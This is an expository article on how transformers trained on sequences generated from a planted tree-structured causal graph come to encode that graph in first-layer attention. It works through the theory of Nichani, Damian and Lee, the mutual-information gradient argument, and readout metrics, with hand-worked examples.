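# Reading latent causal graphs from the attention of transformers trained on structured sequences

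## What is planted in the data, and what counts as reading it out?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in a language model, plain symbols in most of the experiments described here) and outputs probabilities for the next token. Its central mechanism, attention, gives every position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it, which set how much information flows from each earlier position to the later one. These weights are easy to extract, and they seem to show which tokens depend on which. This is hard to check on ordinary text, because nobody knows the true dependencies in an English paragraph.

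Some researchers therefore make the text themselves. They choose a graph that specifies which earlier positions each token depends on, generate sequences from it, and train a transformer on the sequences alone. They then compare the trained model's attention with the graph. Papers in the field call this graph the latent causal graph. "Planted graph" is a plainer name, because the experimenter put it there and knows it exactly.

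### Next-token prediction, chains and graphs

Next-token prediction means estimating $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "sun" and low probabilities to unrelated words. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

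The simplest random sequence with any structure is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A transition matrix lists those probabilities, one row for each possible current token. Here is one for a three-letter alphabet:

| Current token | next is A | next is B | next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

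If such a chain runs long enough, the letter frequencies settle at fixed values, called the stationary distribution. For this matrix, each letter's frequency is one third.

In a chain, every token depends on its left neighbour. In a directed acyclic graph over positions, a token can depend on any earlier tokens. The graph's nodes are the positions $1, \dots, T$, and an arrow from $j$ to $i$ means that the token at $i$ depends directly on the token at $j$. Arrows only run forward, so no path can loop back. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, use the standard vocabulary, in which $j$ is a parent of $i$, a position without parents is a root, and a graph where no position has more than one parent is a tree (strictly, a collection of separate trees if it has several roots). The graph can also be written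 as an adjacency matrix, a square table of zeros and ones. Here each child has a row and each candidate parent has a column, so a child with one parent has a single 1 in its row.

### The task of Nichani, Damian and Lee

Most of the work on this question builds on a task from *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024). The planted graph in this task is a tree, and it stays the same for the whole training set.

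1. Draw a new transition matrix $\pi$ at random.
2. Fill positions 1 to $T-1$ in order. A root gets a token from the stationary distribution of $\pi$. Any other position gets a token from the row of $\pi$ that belongs to its parent's token.
3. Fill the last position, $T$, with a token drawn uniformly from the alphabet, and draw the target $s_{T+1}$ from that token's row.

The model receives $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and has to predict the target.

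Their small illustration has six positions. Position 1 is a root and the parent of positions 2 and 3. Position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Position 6, the last, is a root by construction.

Suppose step 1 produces the matrix above. Position 1 draws from the stationary distribution and gets A. Positions 2 and 3 both have position 1 as their parent, so both draw from row A; say both get B (probability 0.7 each). Position 4 draws from row B, because its parent is position 2, and gets C (0.7). Position 5 also draws from row B, because its parent, position 3, holds B too, but it gets A (0.2). Position 6 gets B from the uniform draw. The sequence is A B B C A B, and the target is drawn from row B, so it is C with probability 0.7, A with 0.2, and B with 0.1.

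Someone who knows the graph but hasn't seen the matrix can make a prediction from those six letters by collecting the children of every earlier B. These are C and A, at positions 4 and 5, which suggests even odds between them. Someone who instead assumes that each letter depends on its left neighbour would collect the letters that follow a B. These are B and C, at positions 3 and 4, so half the probability goes to B, the least likely letter. Two observations make a poor estimate either way, but in a long sequence the first method converges on the true row and the second in general does not.

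The model thus needs to know two things, the matrix and the graph. The matrix changes with every sequence, so the model cannot store it in its weights and has to estimate it from the sequence at hand, which is called in-context learning. The graph never changes and is not stated in any single sequence, so the model would naturally store it in its weights. The task is a good test bed because the experimenter knows that a strong predictor benefits from the graph, and that the graph would have to be somewhere in the trained model.

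Two familiar problems are special cases. If the parent of every position $i$ is $i-1$, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain with an unknown transition matrix (apart from the uniformly drawn last token). If every even position $2k$ has parent $2k-1$, every odd position is a root, and row $x$ of the transition matrix puts probability 1 on $f(x)$, the sequence is a list of input-output pairs, $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$, with a new function $f$ for each sequence. To predict the output for a new $x$, the model needs to match each output to the input just before it and ignore the equally close input just after it.

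### One attention head

An attention head takes a vector $x_i$ for each position $i$, which holds information about the token there and the position itself. It multiplies $x_i$ by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ is the attention score of $i$ for $j$.

Two further operations turn scores into weights. The causal mask replaces the score with $-\infty$ wherever $j$ lies after $i$, so that no information flows backwards from the tokens still to come. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum over the row:

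$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\text{score}_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\text{score}_{ik}}}.$$

The attention pattern is the table of all $a_{ij}$. Each row sums to 1, and masked entries are 0. The head's output at $i$ is the average of the values at positions 1 to $i$, weighted by row $i$. When $a_{ij}$ is large, people say that $i$ "attends to" $j$.

If all four scores for position 4 in the example are zero, each weight is 1/4. If the score for its parent, position 2, rises to 3 while the others stay at zero, the weight on position 2 becomes $e^3/(e^3+3)$, about 0.87, and the others drop to about 0.04 each. A weight of exactly 1 would need an infinite score gap. A root has no parent, but its row must still sum to 1, so its weight has to fall on some position anyway.

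Arrows in the planted graph run from parent to child, while attention runs from child to parent. If a head represented the graph perfectly, every non-root row of its attention pattern would match the corresponding row of the adjacency matrix.

To see where in the head the graph could sit, let $x_i$ be the one-hot codes (all zeros except a single 1) for the token at $i$ and the position $i$, placed side by side, and let $A$ be the product of the query and key matrices. The score $x_i^\top A x_j$ then splits into four terms: one depends on the two tokens, one on the token at $i$ and the position $j$, one on the position $i$ and the token at $j$, and one only on the two positions. The position block is the part of $A$ that produces the last term. If the rest of $A$ is zero, the head has the same attention pattern on every sequence, which suits a graph that is the same in every sequence.

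### Why prediction needs the parent: the induction head

One head of this kind cannot solve the task alone. It can move the parent's token to the child, but other parts of the model must find the relevant children and count them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the known circuit for the chain case, the induction head, as a pair of attention heads in different layers. Given a text of the form … A B … A, the pair raises the probability of B. The first head copies into each position the token just before it, so the position holding B also stores A. The second head attends to that position because the stored A matches the current token, and copies the B it finds there.

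In the random-matrix task, a single match is not enough because different letters may have followed A. The second head has to attend equally to all matches and average the letters that followed. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on the pure chain version, with two or three letters and a new matrix for each sequence. They found this averaging circuit and called it a statistical induction head.

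For a general planted graph, only the first head changes. It has to copy the parent's token instead of the previous one. On A B B C A B, it would attach A to positions 2 and 3, and B to positions 4 and 5. The second head, starting from the final B, matches positions 4 and 5 and averages their own tokens, C and A, as in the earlier hand calculation. Without the first step, the second head has nothing useful to match on, because the C at position 4 doesn't show that its parent was a B. Nichani and colleagues write down weights that carry out the whole computation, with the adjacency matrix, multiplied by a large number, in the position block of the first layer.

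### The disentangled transformer

Such weights are hard to find in an ordinary transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream, so after one layer the position's own token and the copied parent token are summed in the same coordinates. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) removed this overlap in *Learning Transformer Programs* by appending each head's output to the vector instead of adding it. They wanted to convert trained transformers into readable Python code, so they also imposed other restrictions, such as limiting attention to one position at a time.

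Nichani and colleagues kept the appending but dropped those restrictions. Their disentangled transformer has only attention layers. It starts from one-hot codes for token and position, uses a single matrix $A$ per head in place of separate query and key matrices, and folds the value matrices into the final output matrix. With 10 letters, 20 positions and one head per layer, the vector at each position has 30 entries at the start, 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second. Each block of the second layer's matrix then has a definite meaning. For example, one block compares the token at the current position with the token that the first layer copied to another position.

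Nichani and colleagues prove that disentangled transformers and ordinary transformers without feed-forward layers (the small networks that normally sit between attention layers) can compute the same functions with the same number of layers and heads, provided the ordinary ones can be wide enough. The proof covers only what the two can represent. Gradient descent might still lead them to different solutions, so finding a clear causal graph in a disentangled model's attention does not guarantee finding one in a standard model's. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses a variant of the disentangled transformer that encodes the distance between positions.

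### Predicting, encoding, recovering

"The transformer learned the graph" can mean at least three things. The model may predict well, with a loss close to the lowest any predictor could reach. It may encode the graph in some definite place in its weights or attention. Or a stated procedure, called a readout, may recover the graph from the trained model without access to the true graph. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

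Good prediction is the easiest to establish in planted data, because the experimenter can compute the lowest achievable average loss. For the matrix above, this is 0.80 (with natural logarithms), because the next letter is random even for a predictor that knows all nine entries. Giving each letter a probability of one third yields a loss of 1.10. A model can score between these two values without using the graph, as the models of Edelman and colleagues did partway through training. They first gave all letters equal probability, then predicted from how often each letter had occurred in the sequence, which lowered the loss without using the parent. Only then, with a sudden drop in the loss, did they predict from what had followed the current letter.

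A model can predict well by a lenient measure while capturing little of the structure behind its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, but the street map reconstructed from the models' outputs bore little resemblance to Manhattan and included streets in physically impossible directions. The paper also gives an extreme toy case, a game of dropping discs into seven columns that are each 1,000 discs high. A "model" that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it contains no information about the board. Part of the problem is that legality is an easy test. Coming close to the lowest possible loss is much harder, but even that doesn't show how the model makes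 its predictions.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, where the obvious solution is for each position to attend to the last bracket still open. All the models they display reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns typically did not look like that solution. The researchers explain this with a theorem showing that many attention patterns, including perfectly uniform ones, allow optimal prediction because later parts of the network can make up for them.

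The best predictor should sometimes use variables other than the parents. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) planted one fixed graph over named variables and listed their values in varying orders, flipping each value's sign at random with a small probability. When a variable's descendants appear before it in the list, they provide evidence about whether its sign flipped, and the predictor with the lowest training loss uses that evidence even though descendants are not causes. Nichani and colleagues' task is favourable in this respect because its arrows only run forward, so no token ever comes after its own descendants.

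So prediction does not establish that a model encodes the planted graph. Even when the model does encode it, a researcher who already knows the graph can search every head in every layer for the one that resembles it, and finding such a head does not show that the graph could be recovered without knowing it. A readout therefore has to specify in advance the layer, the head and the rule that turns scores into edges. The rule can itself depend on knowledge of the graph. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares two rules on time series of several variables. One keeps the $k$ strongest candidates for each variable, and the other keeps every candidate whose share is larger than it would be if all candidates had equal shares. In the paper's experiments, the first rule works better when there are many candidates, but someone has to choose $k$, and the right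 value depends on the graph.

### Scoring a readout

To see how the usual measures differ, suppose a trained model has the following first-layer attention pattern in the six-position example. The numbers are invented.

| Position | True parent | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 | on 5 | on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | | |
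| 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 6 | none | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nichani and colleagues report average attention on the true parent, which is the mean of $a_{i,p(i)}$ over the positions $i$ that have a parent $p(i)$. Here it is $(0.90+0.80+0.30+0.80)/4 = 0.70$. The baseline is 0.32, the score that perfectly even attention would get on a graph this short. Because the true graph is needed to pick out the entries to average, the measure tests encoding rather than recovery.

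The share of correct top-weighted parents measures only how often the largest weight in a row falls on the true parent. It does for positions 2, 3 and 5 but not for 4, so the share is 3/4. This measure can differ from average attention. A model that put 0.4 on every true parent and spread the rest thinly would score 1 on this measure but 0.4 on average attention.

Neither of them penalises false arrows into roots, because both leave the roots out. A readout that works without the true graph cannot leave them out. If it reports the top-weighted earlier position for every position from 2 on, it outputs five arrows: 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 2→6. Three are true, so precision (the share of reported arrows that are true) is 3/5. The true graph has four arrows, so recall (the share of true arrows reported) is 3/4. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.75/(0.6+0.75)$, or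 0.67. If the readout reports an arrow only when the weight exceeds 0.4, the false arrow into position 6 disappears and F1 rises to 0.75, although the model is the same. Tuning that threshold against the planted graph uses the answer, so the result no longer counts as recovery.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) defines structural Hamming distance as the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one, so lower is better. The five-arrow graph has a distance of 3, because one must delete 3→4 and 2→6 and add 2→4. When every arrow is known to run forward, there are no reversals, so the distance is the number of false arrows plus the number of missing ones. It does not adjust for size, so a distance of 3 is bad on six positions and excellent on a thousand. It also penalizes readouts that report very little only lightly.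 An empty graph has a distance of 4 here, only one worse than the five-arrow graph, even though its F1 is 0.

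## Why does gradient descent put the graph in the first attention layer?

A transformer would predict better if its weights stored the planted graph, but that doesn't guarantee that training will put it there. Gradient descent starts from weights that contain no trace of the graph and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer model, these changes lead to weights that encode the graph. Their proof builds on a solution they wrote down by hand.

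### The solution, layer by layer

The solution consists of two matrices. The position block of the first layer, $A^{(1)}$, is the adjacency matrix multiplied by a large number $\beta_1$. The second layer's matrix, $A^{(2)}$, has a row and a column for each of the $S$ letters of the alphabet, with a large number $\beta_2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it produces a high score only when two letters are the same.

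1. **Layer one copies parents.** In the row of a position with a parent, the softmax puts almost all the weight on that parent, and the head appends the parent's token to the position's vector. A root has a row of zeros, so it attends equally to itself and everything before it, and receives the average of those tokens.
2. **Layer two finds matches.** The last position compares its own token with the copied token at every position. The score is $\beta_2$ where the two agree and 0 where they differ. At a root, the score is $\beta_2$ times the share of tokens up to that root that agree with the last one.
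3. **The output averages.** The model averages the tokens at all positions, weighted by the attention of layer two, and gives the result as its prediction.

For the sequence A B B C A B from the six-position example, with $\beta_1$ very large and $\beta_2 = 5$, layer one copies A into positions 1, 2 and 3 and B into positions 4 and 5. Position 6, a root, receives an average that is half B. The last token is B, so the six scores are 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and 2.5. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.476 on each of positions 4 and 5, 0.039 on position 6, and 0.003 on each of the others. The prediction is therefore 0.479 for A, 0.476 for C and 0.045 for B, close to the even split between A and C that someone who knew the graph would calculate. The small probability for B is leakage, which disappears as $\beta_2$ grows.

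In the limit of large $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the output is a ratio of two counts:

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\text{number of children that hold } s' \text{ and whose parent holds } s_T}{\text{number of children whose parent holds } s_T}.$$

The question is whether training reaches these tables if both of them are free to change. With $X$ for the table of one-hot token codes and $x_T$ for the code of the last token, the model to train is

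$$f(s_{1:T}) = X^\top\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(A^{(1)})\, X\, A^{(2)\top} x_T\Big),$$

where the inner softmax works row by row and respects the causal mask.

### The gradient of one row

Training starts with $A^{(1)}$ at zero, so every position attends evenly to itself and everything before it. $A^{(2)}$ starts as the identity matrix times a tiny positive number $\beta_0$, so attention in the second layer is almost even too. The untrained model therefore predicts each letter roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred in the sequence. Edelman and colleagues saw their transformers use the same strategy for a while partway through training.

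Because $\beta_0$ is tiny, a linear approximation can replace the outer softmax. Let $a_{ij}$ be the first-layer attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\hat\mu(s')$ the share of letter $s'$ in the sequence. If the last token is $s$, the model's prediction for $s'$ is approximately

$$\hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i \big(\mathbf 1[s_i = s'] - \hat\mu(s')\big)\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[s_j = s],$$

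where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. More attention from $i$ to $j$ thus raises the prediction for whatever letter sits at $i$, but only in sequences where $j$ holds the same letter as the last position. Whether this lowers the loss depends on how well the letters at $j$ and $i$ resemble a genuine parent and child.

The calculus makes that resemblance precise. Differentiating $-\log p$ divides by the predicted probability, which here is close to $\hat\mu(s')$, and in a long sequence $\hat\mu(s')$ is close to the stationary probability $\mu_\pi(s')$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $a_{ij}$ is then approximately $-\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,g_{ij}$, with

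$$g_{ij} = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\;\rho_\pi(s,s')\Big] - 1, \qquad \rho_\pi(s,s') = \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}.$$

The ratio $\rho_\pi(s,s')$ is the factor by which a parent $s$ makes the letter $s'$ more likely than usual. The sum averages this factor over the pairs of letters that occur at $j$ and $i$, and the expectation averages over transition matrices. If the two positions are independent, $g_{ij}$ is 0.

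Training adjusts the scores $A^{(1)}_{ij}$, however, and reaches the attention weights only through the softmax. This adds one more factor:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(1)}_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\; a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_{k \le i} a_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big).$$

A score rises when its $g$ is above the row's current attention-weighted average and falls when it is below, so the candidate with the largest $g$ in each row gains on all the others. The approximation error inside the bracket shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sequence length, roughly the number of independent observations in one sequence.

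### Why the parent wins

If $j$ is the true parent of $i$, the pair $(s, s')$ occurs at these positions with probability $\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)\,\rho_\pi(s,s')\Big] - 1.$$

This is a known measure of dependence. The chi-squared mutual information of two variables $Y$ and $Z$ is

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} \frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)\,P(z)} - 1,$$

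which is zero exactly when they are independent. With the parent as $Y$ and the child as $Z$, the numerator is $\mu_\pi(s)^2\pi(s'\mid s)^2$ and the denominator $\mu_\pi(s)\,\mu_\pi(s')$. Their quotient is $\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)\,\rho_\pi(s,s')$, so the two expressions agree. The parent's $g$ is thus the chi-squared mutual information between parent and child, worked out separately for each transition matrix and then averaged.

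For any other position $j$, $g_{ij}$ is not a mutual information, because it multiplies the pair probabilities at $(j,i)$ by those of a true edge. But the elementary inequality $xy \le (x^2+y^2)/2$ bounds it by the average of two mutual informations:

$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_{p(i)} \mid \pi) + \tfrac12\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_j \mid \pi).$$

By the data processing inequality, if $W$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then $W$ cannot carry more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. In a tree whose arrows all run forward, every connection between position $i$ and an earlier position passes through the parent of $i$. No earlier position can therefore carry more information about $s_i$ than the parent does, so $g_{ij}$ cannot exceed $g_{i,p(i)}$.

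A tie would still keep attention from concentrating on the parent, so Nichani and colleagues also need a strict gap. They show that each extra step along the graph multiplies the available information by at most $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant such that every transition probability exceeds $\gamma/S$. The parent therefore provides more information than any other position by at least $\gamma^3/(2S)$.

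This argument doesn't rule out a position attending to itself, because a token carries more information about itself than its parent does. Here $g_{ii}$ equals the average of $\sum_s \pi(s \mid s)$ minus 1, which can be large if letters tend to repeat. The proof assumes that each entry of the transition matrix averages $1/S$ over the training data, which makes $g_{ii}$ exactly zero.

A root is independent of all earlier positions, so every $g$ in its row is zero and the row keeps its even starting pattern.

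### A worked case with two letters

With two letters, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Let the child repeat its parent's letter with probability $(1+L)/2$ and switch with probability $(1-L)/2$. The number $L$ is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix (the first is always 1). At $L = 0.8$ the child repeats its parent's letter nine times in ten, and at $L = -0.8$ it switches nine times in ten. Suppose each training sequence uses one of these two matrices, with equal probability.

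Take two positions that are $d$ steps apart in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each of the two equal pairs of letters has probability $(1+L^d)/4$, and each of the two unequal pairs has probability $(1-L^d)/4$. The factor $\pi(s'\mid s)/\mu_\pi(s')$ is $1+L$ for equal letters and $1-L$ for unequal ones. For a given matrix, the sum in the gradient formula comes to

$$\frac{(1+L)(1+L^d) + (1-L)(1-L^d)}{2} - 1 = L^{d+1}.$$

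The path between the two positions contributes $L^d$, and the step from the last token to the target the model has to predict contributes the remaining factor of $L$. At $d=1$ the result is $L^2$, which matches the chi-squared formula for parent and child.

Position 4 of the example graph has a candidate at every distance up to 3. Its parent, position 2, is one step away, and its grandparent, position 1, is two steps away. Its parent's sibling, position 3, is three steps away, two up and one down.

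| Candidate for position 4 | Distance | $L = 0.8$ | $L = -0.8$ | Average $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 4 itself | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Position 2 (parent) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Position 1 (grandparent) | 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Position 3 (parent's sibling) | 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In a switching sequence, the grandparent usually holds the same letter as its grandchild, whereas a parent and child usually hold different letters. This cancels the grandparent's gain from repeating sequences. The parent's sibling has no such cancellation, so its value comes closest to the parent's, even though it is not an ancestor of position 4. Its value of 0.41 also satisfies the general bound. The chi-squared mutual information at distance 3 is $L^6$, or 0.26, and averaging this with 0.64 gives a bound of 0.45.

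If these positions are the first in a long sequence, row 4 starts with a weight of 1/4 on each candidate, and the average $g$ is 0.26. Positions 2 and 3 both have above-average $g$, so their attention scores rise at first, with the score of position 2, the parent, rising about two and a half times as fast. As weight shifts to the parent, the row's average $g$ climbs past position 3's value of 0.41, and position 3's score begins to fall. Anyone who reads the attention pattern too early could mistake position 3 for a second parent.

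The same table shows why the assumption about averages is needed. If every sequence had $L = 0.8$, position 4 itself would score 0.80, higher than the parent's 0.64, and the early gradient would train each position to attend to itself. In this example the parent scores higher as long as repeating matrices make up less than 90% of the training data, so the mix doesn't have to be exactly even, but the matrices do need some variety.

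### The link to the Chow-Liu algorithm

In 1968 Chow and Liu published a method for fitting a tree to a set of variables. It measures the mutual information between every pair of variables and keeps the tree whose edges have the largest total. If the order of the variables is known and edges can only run forward, each variable simply picks the earlier variable with which it shares the most information, or none if it shares no information with any. Nichani and colleagues present this special case as an ideal procedure for recovering the planted graph, and describe the first layer's training as an imitation of it.

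The resemblance depends on measuring the information within each sequence, given its transition matrix. In the two-letter example, if all the sequences were pooled, parent and child would hold the same letter exactly half the time, as if they were independent, while grandparent and grandchild would agree 82% of the time. Chow and Liu's method, applied to the pooled letters, would therefore draw edges between positions two steps apart instead of between parent and child.

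Gradient descent avoids this error because the target comes from the same matrix as the rest of the sequence. This supplies the extra factor of $L$, which turns the pooled averages of $L$, $L^2$ and $L^3$ into averages of $L^2$, $L^3$ and $L^4$, so the parent scores highest again. The imitation is inexact in other respects. For positions other than the parent, the gradient contains $g_{ij}$ instead of mutual information, and training has no explicit step for deciding that a position has no parent.

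### The two theorems

Nichani and colleagues show by induction that once the first gradient step puts the parent's score ahead, it stays ahead through every later step until nearly all the weight of the row is on the parent. They then freeze $A^{(1)}$ and train $A^{(2)}$. Because of the symmetry of the data, only one number in $A^{(2)}$ can change, the gap between its diagonal and the other entries. They prove that this gap keeps growing until it is of the order of $\log T_{\text{eff}}$.

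Theorem 1 requires a planted graph in which each position has at most one parent, and it places these conditions on the data:

- Every transition probability is above $\gamma/S$.
- The rows of each matrix differ enough from its stationary distribution, in the sense that $\sum_s \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) - \mu_\pi \rVert^2 \ge \gamma^2/S$. If they did not, a parent would barely affect its child.
- Relabelling the letters does not change the distribution from which the matrices come.
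- The average matrix has $1/S$ in every entry.
- At least a share $\gamma$ of the positions have a parent.
- The effective sequence length $T_{\text{eff}}$, which is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves on any one tree, exceeds some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$.

Then there are learning rates and numbers of steps for which the trained model satisfies two bounds:

$$L(\hat\theta) - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}}, \qquad a_{i,p(i)} \ge 1 - O\!\left(\frac1T\right) \text{ for every } i \text{ with a parent.}$$

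Here $L^*$ is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, $c$ is a constant, and $\lesssim$ hides factors that depend on $\gamma$ and $S$. One bound concerns prediction and the other encoding.

The bound on attention is much stronger than the bound on the loss. In the proof, the exponent in the loss bound is $\gamma/24$. The two-letter example meets all the conditions on its matrices for any $\gamma$ below 0.2, and at 0.2, $T_{\text{eff}}$ would have to grow by a factor of $2^{120}$ to halve the bound, even ignoring the logarithms. Real training may do far better than the bound guarantees, but no experiment will approach the limit that the bound describes. The parent's guaranteed lead is also conservative, at 0.002 in that example compared with a true lead of 0.23.

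Theorem 1 gives no bound for roots. A lemma in its proof shows that the attention rows of later roots stay close to uniform, but the lemma is too weak to be useful for the earliest roots. This gap matters for a readout that has to tell roots from children.

The conditions also exclude one of the motivating cases, in which each sequence lists inputs and outputs of a function. The transition matrix then consists of zeros and ones, and no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the first condition. Matrices whose rows are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random probabilities, meet the conditions with probability 0.99 for a suitable constant $\gamma$, but the theorem requires the conditions to hold with certainty.

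Theorem 2 concerns transition matrices unlike those in training. If every entry of a new matrix is at least $\gamma/S$, then with probability at least 0.99 over the sequences it generates, every predicted probability is within about $\log T / T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}$ of the true one. The matrix does not have to resemble the training matrices in any other way. A model trained only on $L = 0.8$ and $L = -0.8$ would also work for $L = 0.3$, or for a matrix that favours one letter, because the solution counts transitions in the sequence and does not store a matrix. The graph, however, is stored in the weights, and Theorem 2 covers only new sequences with the same graph as in training.

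### What the proof settles in advance

The proof simplifies training in several ways. It uses the exact expected loss, as if every step averaged over infinitely many sequences, so sampling noise never pushes a score in the wrong direction. It also assumes that the two layers are trained in separate stages, whereas in ordinary training all the weights change together.

The starting point matters too. Nichani and colleagues start $A^{(2)}$ at $\beta_0 I$, a small multiple of the identity, which biases the second layer toward matching letters from the outset. The first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so if $A^{(2)}$ started at zero, the first layer of this model would not change. In their experiments with single-parent graphs, however, they started all the trainable weights at zero, and the networks had to learn the matching rule.

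The most important restriction is on which weights can be nonzero. Nichani and colleagues first trained full disentangled transformers and saw that only three blocks of weights became large. For the proof, they then fixed all weights outside those blocks at zero. They also kept the output block fixed. With 10 letters and 20 positions, the full model has 5,700 weights. The reduced model has 310 that training can change: 210 in the part of the position block that the causal mask leaves open, and 100 in $A^{(2)}$.

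In the reduced model, $A^{(2)}$ compares letters and has no access to positions, so only the position block of the first layer can hold the graph. The graph therefore ends up in the first layer partly because of the model's design. The theorem proves that, for any tree that meets the conditions, gradient descent fills this block with the correct graph, when it could have filled it with something else or left it nearly uniform. The evidence that an unrestricted model learns the graph in the same block comes from experiments on trained networks.

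### Two-state chains and the order of learning

Edelman and colleagues studied a narrower problem, in which the planted graph is always a chain and the proofs use a two-letter alphabet. Their theory covers part of what Nichani and colleagues assume. They also simplify the model differently, by dropping the softmax. Their minimal model has a table $W_k$ for comparing letters, like $A^{(2)}$, and a list of weights $v_1, v_2, v_3, \dots$ for looking back $0, 1, 2, \dots$ positions. Learning the graph means making $v_2$, the weight on the previous token, larger than the rest.

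The entries of $W_k$ all start out equal, so matching letters get no extra weight. The entries of $v$ also start out equal to one another. Edelman and colleagues calculate what two steps of gradient descent do from there. In the first step, the diagonal of $W_k$ grows about four times as much as its other entries, so the matching rule starts to form. That step mostly raises $v_1$, the weight on the current token, so $v$ does not yet reflect the chain. $v_2$ becomes the largest entry of $v$ only in the second step, once $W_k$ gives more weight to matches.

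The second layer thus learns before the first, the reverse of the order in Nichani and colleagues' proof. The two accounts are consistent because their proof starts with the matching rule that emerges from the first step here. Both imply that the first layer receives a useful signal about the graph only after the second layer has some tendency to match letters.

This also suggests why training can stall. A uniform $W_k$ with a large $v_1$ amounts to counting letters, so a slow start in the second layer pushes the model towards letter counts. Edelman and colleagues tested this idea by training transformers on chains in which both letters are equally common, so letter counts are useless. These models learned much faster and skipped the long plateau, even when evaluated on the original mix of chains.

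For symmetric chains, the gradient that $v$ receives from the matching rule contains the same quantity as the worked example. The push on the weight for looking back $d$ positions is proportional to the average of $L^{d+1}$, apart from a factor that counts the places in the sequence where that distance fits. If $L$ is as often positive as negative, this average is zero at even distances and positive at odd ones. Edelman and colleagues predicted from their calculation that a model would favour looking back an odd number of tokens, although only the previous token is useful. They then found this alternating pattern in real two-layer transformers shortly before the second sharp drop in the loss. This is good evidence that the formula holds beyond the simplified models used to derive it, at least for chains with two letters.

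The proof that two steps suffice to reach the correct solution relies on further assumptions. The first step uses all two-letter chains. The second uses only symmetric chains that are close to coin flips, with weight decay strong enough to erase the earlier weights. Weak chains help because their dependence fades so quickly along the graph that almost only the direct edge remains. In the formula, if $L$ varies evenly between −1 and 1, the averages at distances 1 and 3 are 1/3 and 1/5, so the rival is strong. If $L$ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the average at distance 1 is about forty times the average at distance 3.

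### What later proofs relaxed

Later work has mostly removed one restriction at a time. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) analyses training on chains in which each token depends on several preceding ones, in a model with multiple heads, a feed-forward network and layer normalization (a step that rescales the vector at each position). Training selects the parents according to a modified chi-squared mutual information, which balances how much information a set of parents provides against the complexity of using more of them. The feed-forward network and the normalization are not the standard versions, which the paper leaves to future work. Cheng and colleagues extend the theory from trees to graphs whose nodes can have several parents, but they replace the prediction loss with an objective chosen for the purpose.

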